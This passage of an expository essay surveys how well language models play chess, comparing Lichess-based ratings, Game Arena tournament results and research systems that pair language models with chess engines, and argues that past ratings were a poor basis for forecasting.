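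Early results were poor. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) notes that a version of GPT-2 trained on chess games lost every game against Stockfish's weakest setting because it repeatedly made illegal moves. The paper gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a rating of around 1750, the level of a decent club player, but more than one model had that name, and they played very differently.

An online table, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, places language models on one scale, anchored by chess programs of fixed strength. Ratings on Lichess, a chess site, run higher than those of the international chess federation. A program that plays random legal moves is rated 400. The words in brackets give the setting for how long a model may reason before it moves.

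| Model | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 83 | 92.9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 51 | 99.7% |
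| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |

The operator of the table is anonymous and many of the ratings rest on few games, so small differences mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon's 95% range, for example, runs from 2038 to 2449. The large differences are still large enough to show that chess strength did not grow with each new model. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which its makers had trained less for conversation, outplayed every model in the table above that was released in the following year and a half. Gemini 3 Pro finally passed it more than two years after its release.

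Small differences in how often models attempt illegal moves add up over a game. If each move is independent of the others, GPT-4 would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt in about one game in 275, and Gemini 4 Carbon in more than nine games in ten. A model's results can therefore depend more on whether an illegal move forfeits the game or only requires another try than on the quality of its legal moves.

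Public tournaments began in August 2025, when Google and its data science site Kaggle launched Game Arena. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quoted a post warning that models were playing games "not very well atm". Eight models met in a knockout, and the organisers ran more than 40 further games per pairing to rank them. According to Chessdom, the models received only text, with no tools and no verification of their moves. OpenAI's o3 won, with an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of Grok 4 at 1395.

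Models did worse in other tests from that period. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) found that, of the models they rated, only o3 was better than the average Chess.com player, whose rating is 611. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs rated 1100, and some lost to random play.

The newest models are much stronger. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on Game Arena in November 2026 and put Gemini 4 Carbon first in chess. It was 188 points above the next model, which implies that it would score about 75% against that model. Most of the paper's authors work for Google, whose models took six of the top seven places in chess, but a Gemini model also leads the anonymous table. Game Arena's ratings only compare the models with one another, so they don't measure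 how far the leader is from the best humans.

The Lichess table converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 to about 2130 on the international scale, just below master level and 750 points below Carlsen's peak. By the Elo formula, the model would score a little over 1% of the points against him at that peak.

Extrapolation was a poor guide to language models' chess ratings. Among models that reason before they move, the best rating in the Lichess table rose by 844 points in the ten months from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, the best model of November 2026 would have had a rating above 2900, well within the grandmaster range. The actual gain in the nine months after Gemini 3.1 Pro was 65 points, which is smaller than the likely error. Forecasters had decades of ratings for chess programs, but three or four language models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend.

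### Models with help

A language model that can run other software could send each position to Stockfish and play the move it returns. The model would then play superhuman chess, but this would be unsurprising because it would show only that the model could operate a program. Asking the model to write its own chess program would be a harder test, but it would test programming. Alpha-beta search and material counting have been in textbooks for decades, and the finished program would do the searching. A forecast that "a language model" will beat the world champion is therefore nearly meaningless unless the forecaster specifies what help the model may have.

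*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) joins a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The language model takes Leela's internal numbers as input, chooses a move and explains it. After seven rounds of training on its own improved explanations, with Stockfish filtering out mistakes, the combined system reached a rating of 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess.

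Much of that strength came from Leela. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave an early version a written description of the board instead of Leela's numbers, its rating fell from 1782 to 514. But the finished system does more than copy Leela. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela's 538 times.

Text-prediction models trained for chess can also play strongly without a separate chess network. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes one, based on the Llama design, with an estimated rating of 2630. Since the design allows play at this level, general-purpose language models probably remain below master level because of their training, as models used to answer letters and write code don't need to play chess like grandmasters.

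### How much has to match

A model's rating on one test may not carry over to another test of the same game. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 in chess and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. In the Lichess table, Gemini's rating is similar, at 2178, but Sol's is 1587. The discrepancy is larger for GPT-5.5. It ranks ninth of 39 models in chess on Game Arena, only 70 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in the Lichess table it is 1,800 points behind and about level with random play. Chess ability alone cannot explain differences that large. The tests also differ in their instructions, opponents and reasoning settings, and probably in what happens after an illegal move.

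An earlier result therefore helps predict a later one only to the extent that the two share a method, a type of game and the rules of the test. AlphaZero's chess and shogi results shared all of these, and anyone who had seen one could have predicted the other. The Stratego result also came from self-play, but Stratego is a different type of game, and AlphaZero's results were little help in predicting when it would be mastered. Language models played the same chess as earlier programs but used a different method and were tested under different rules, so sixty years of computer chess gave almost no information about when an unaided model would play well.

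Plomecka and colleagues ran the same models through ten games on one platform, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the game from other factors. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in both chess and draughts, but Claude Opus 5 was 26th in chess and 6th in draughts, while Grok 4.6 was 21st in chess and 34th in draughts. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, but Opus 5 won their matches in every board game with open information except chess, and Sol won at chess, poker and bargaining. Knowing how well a model played draughts would have given a forecaster some idea of how well it played chess, but a much poorer one than AlphaZero's shogi results gave of its chess.
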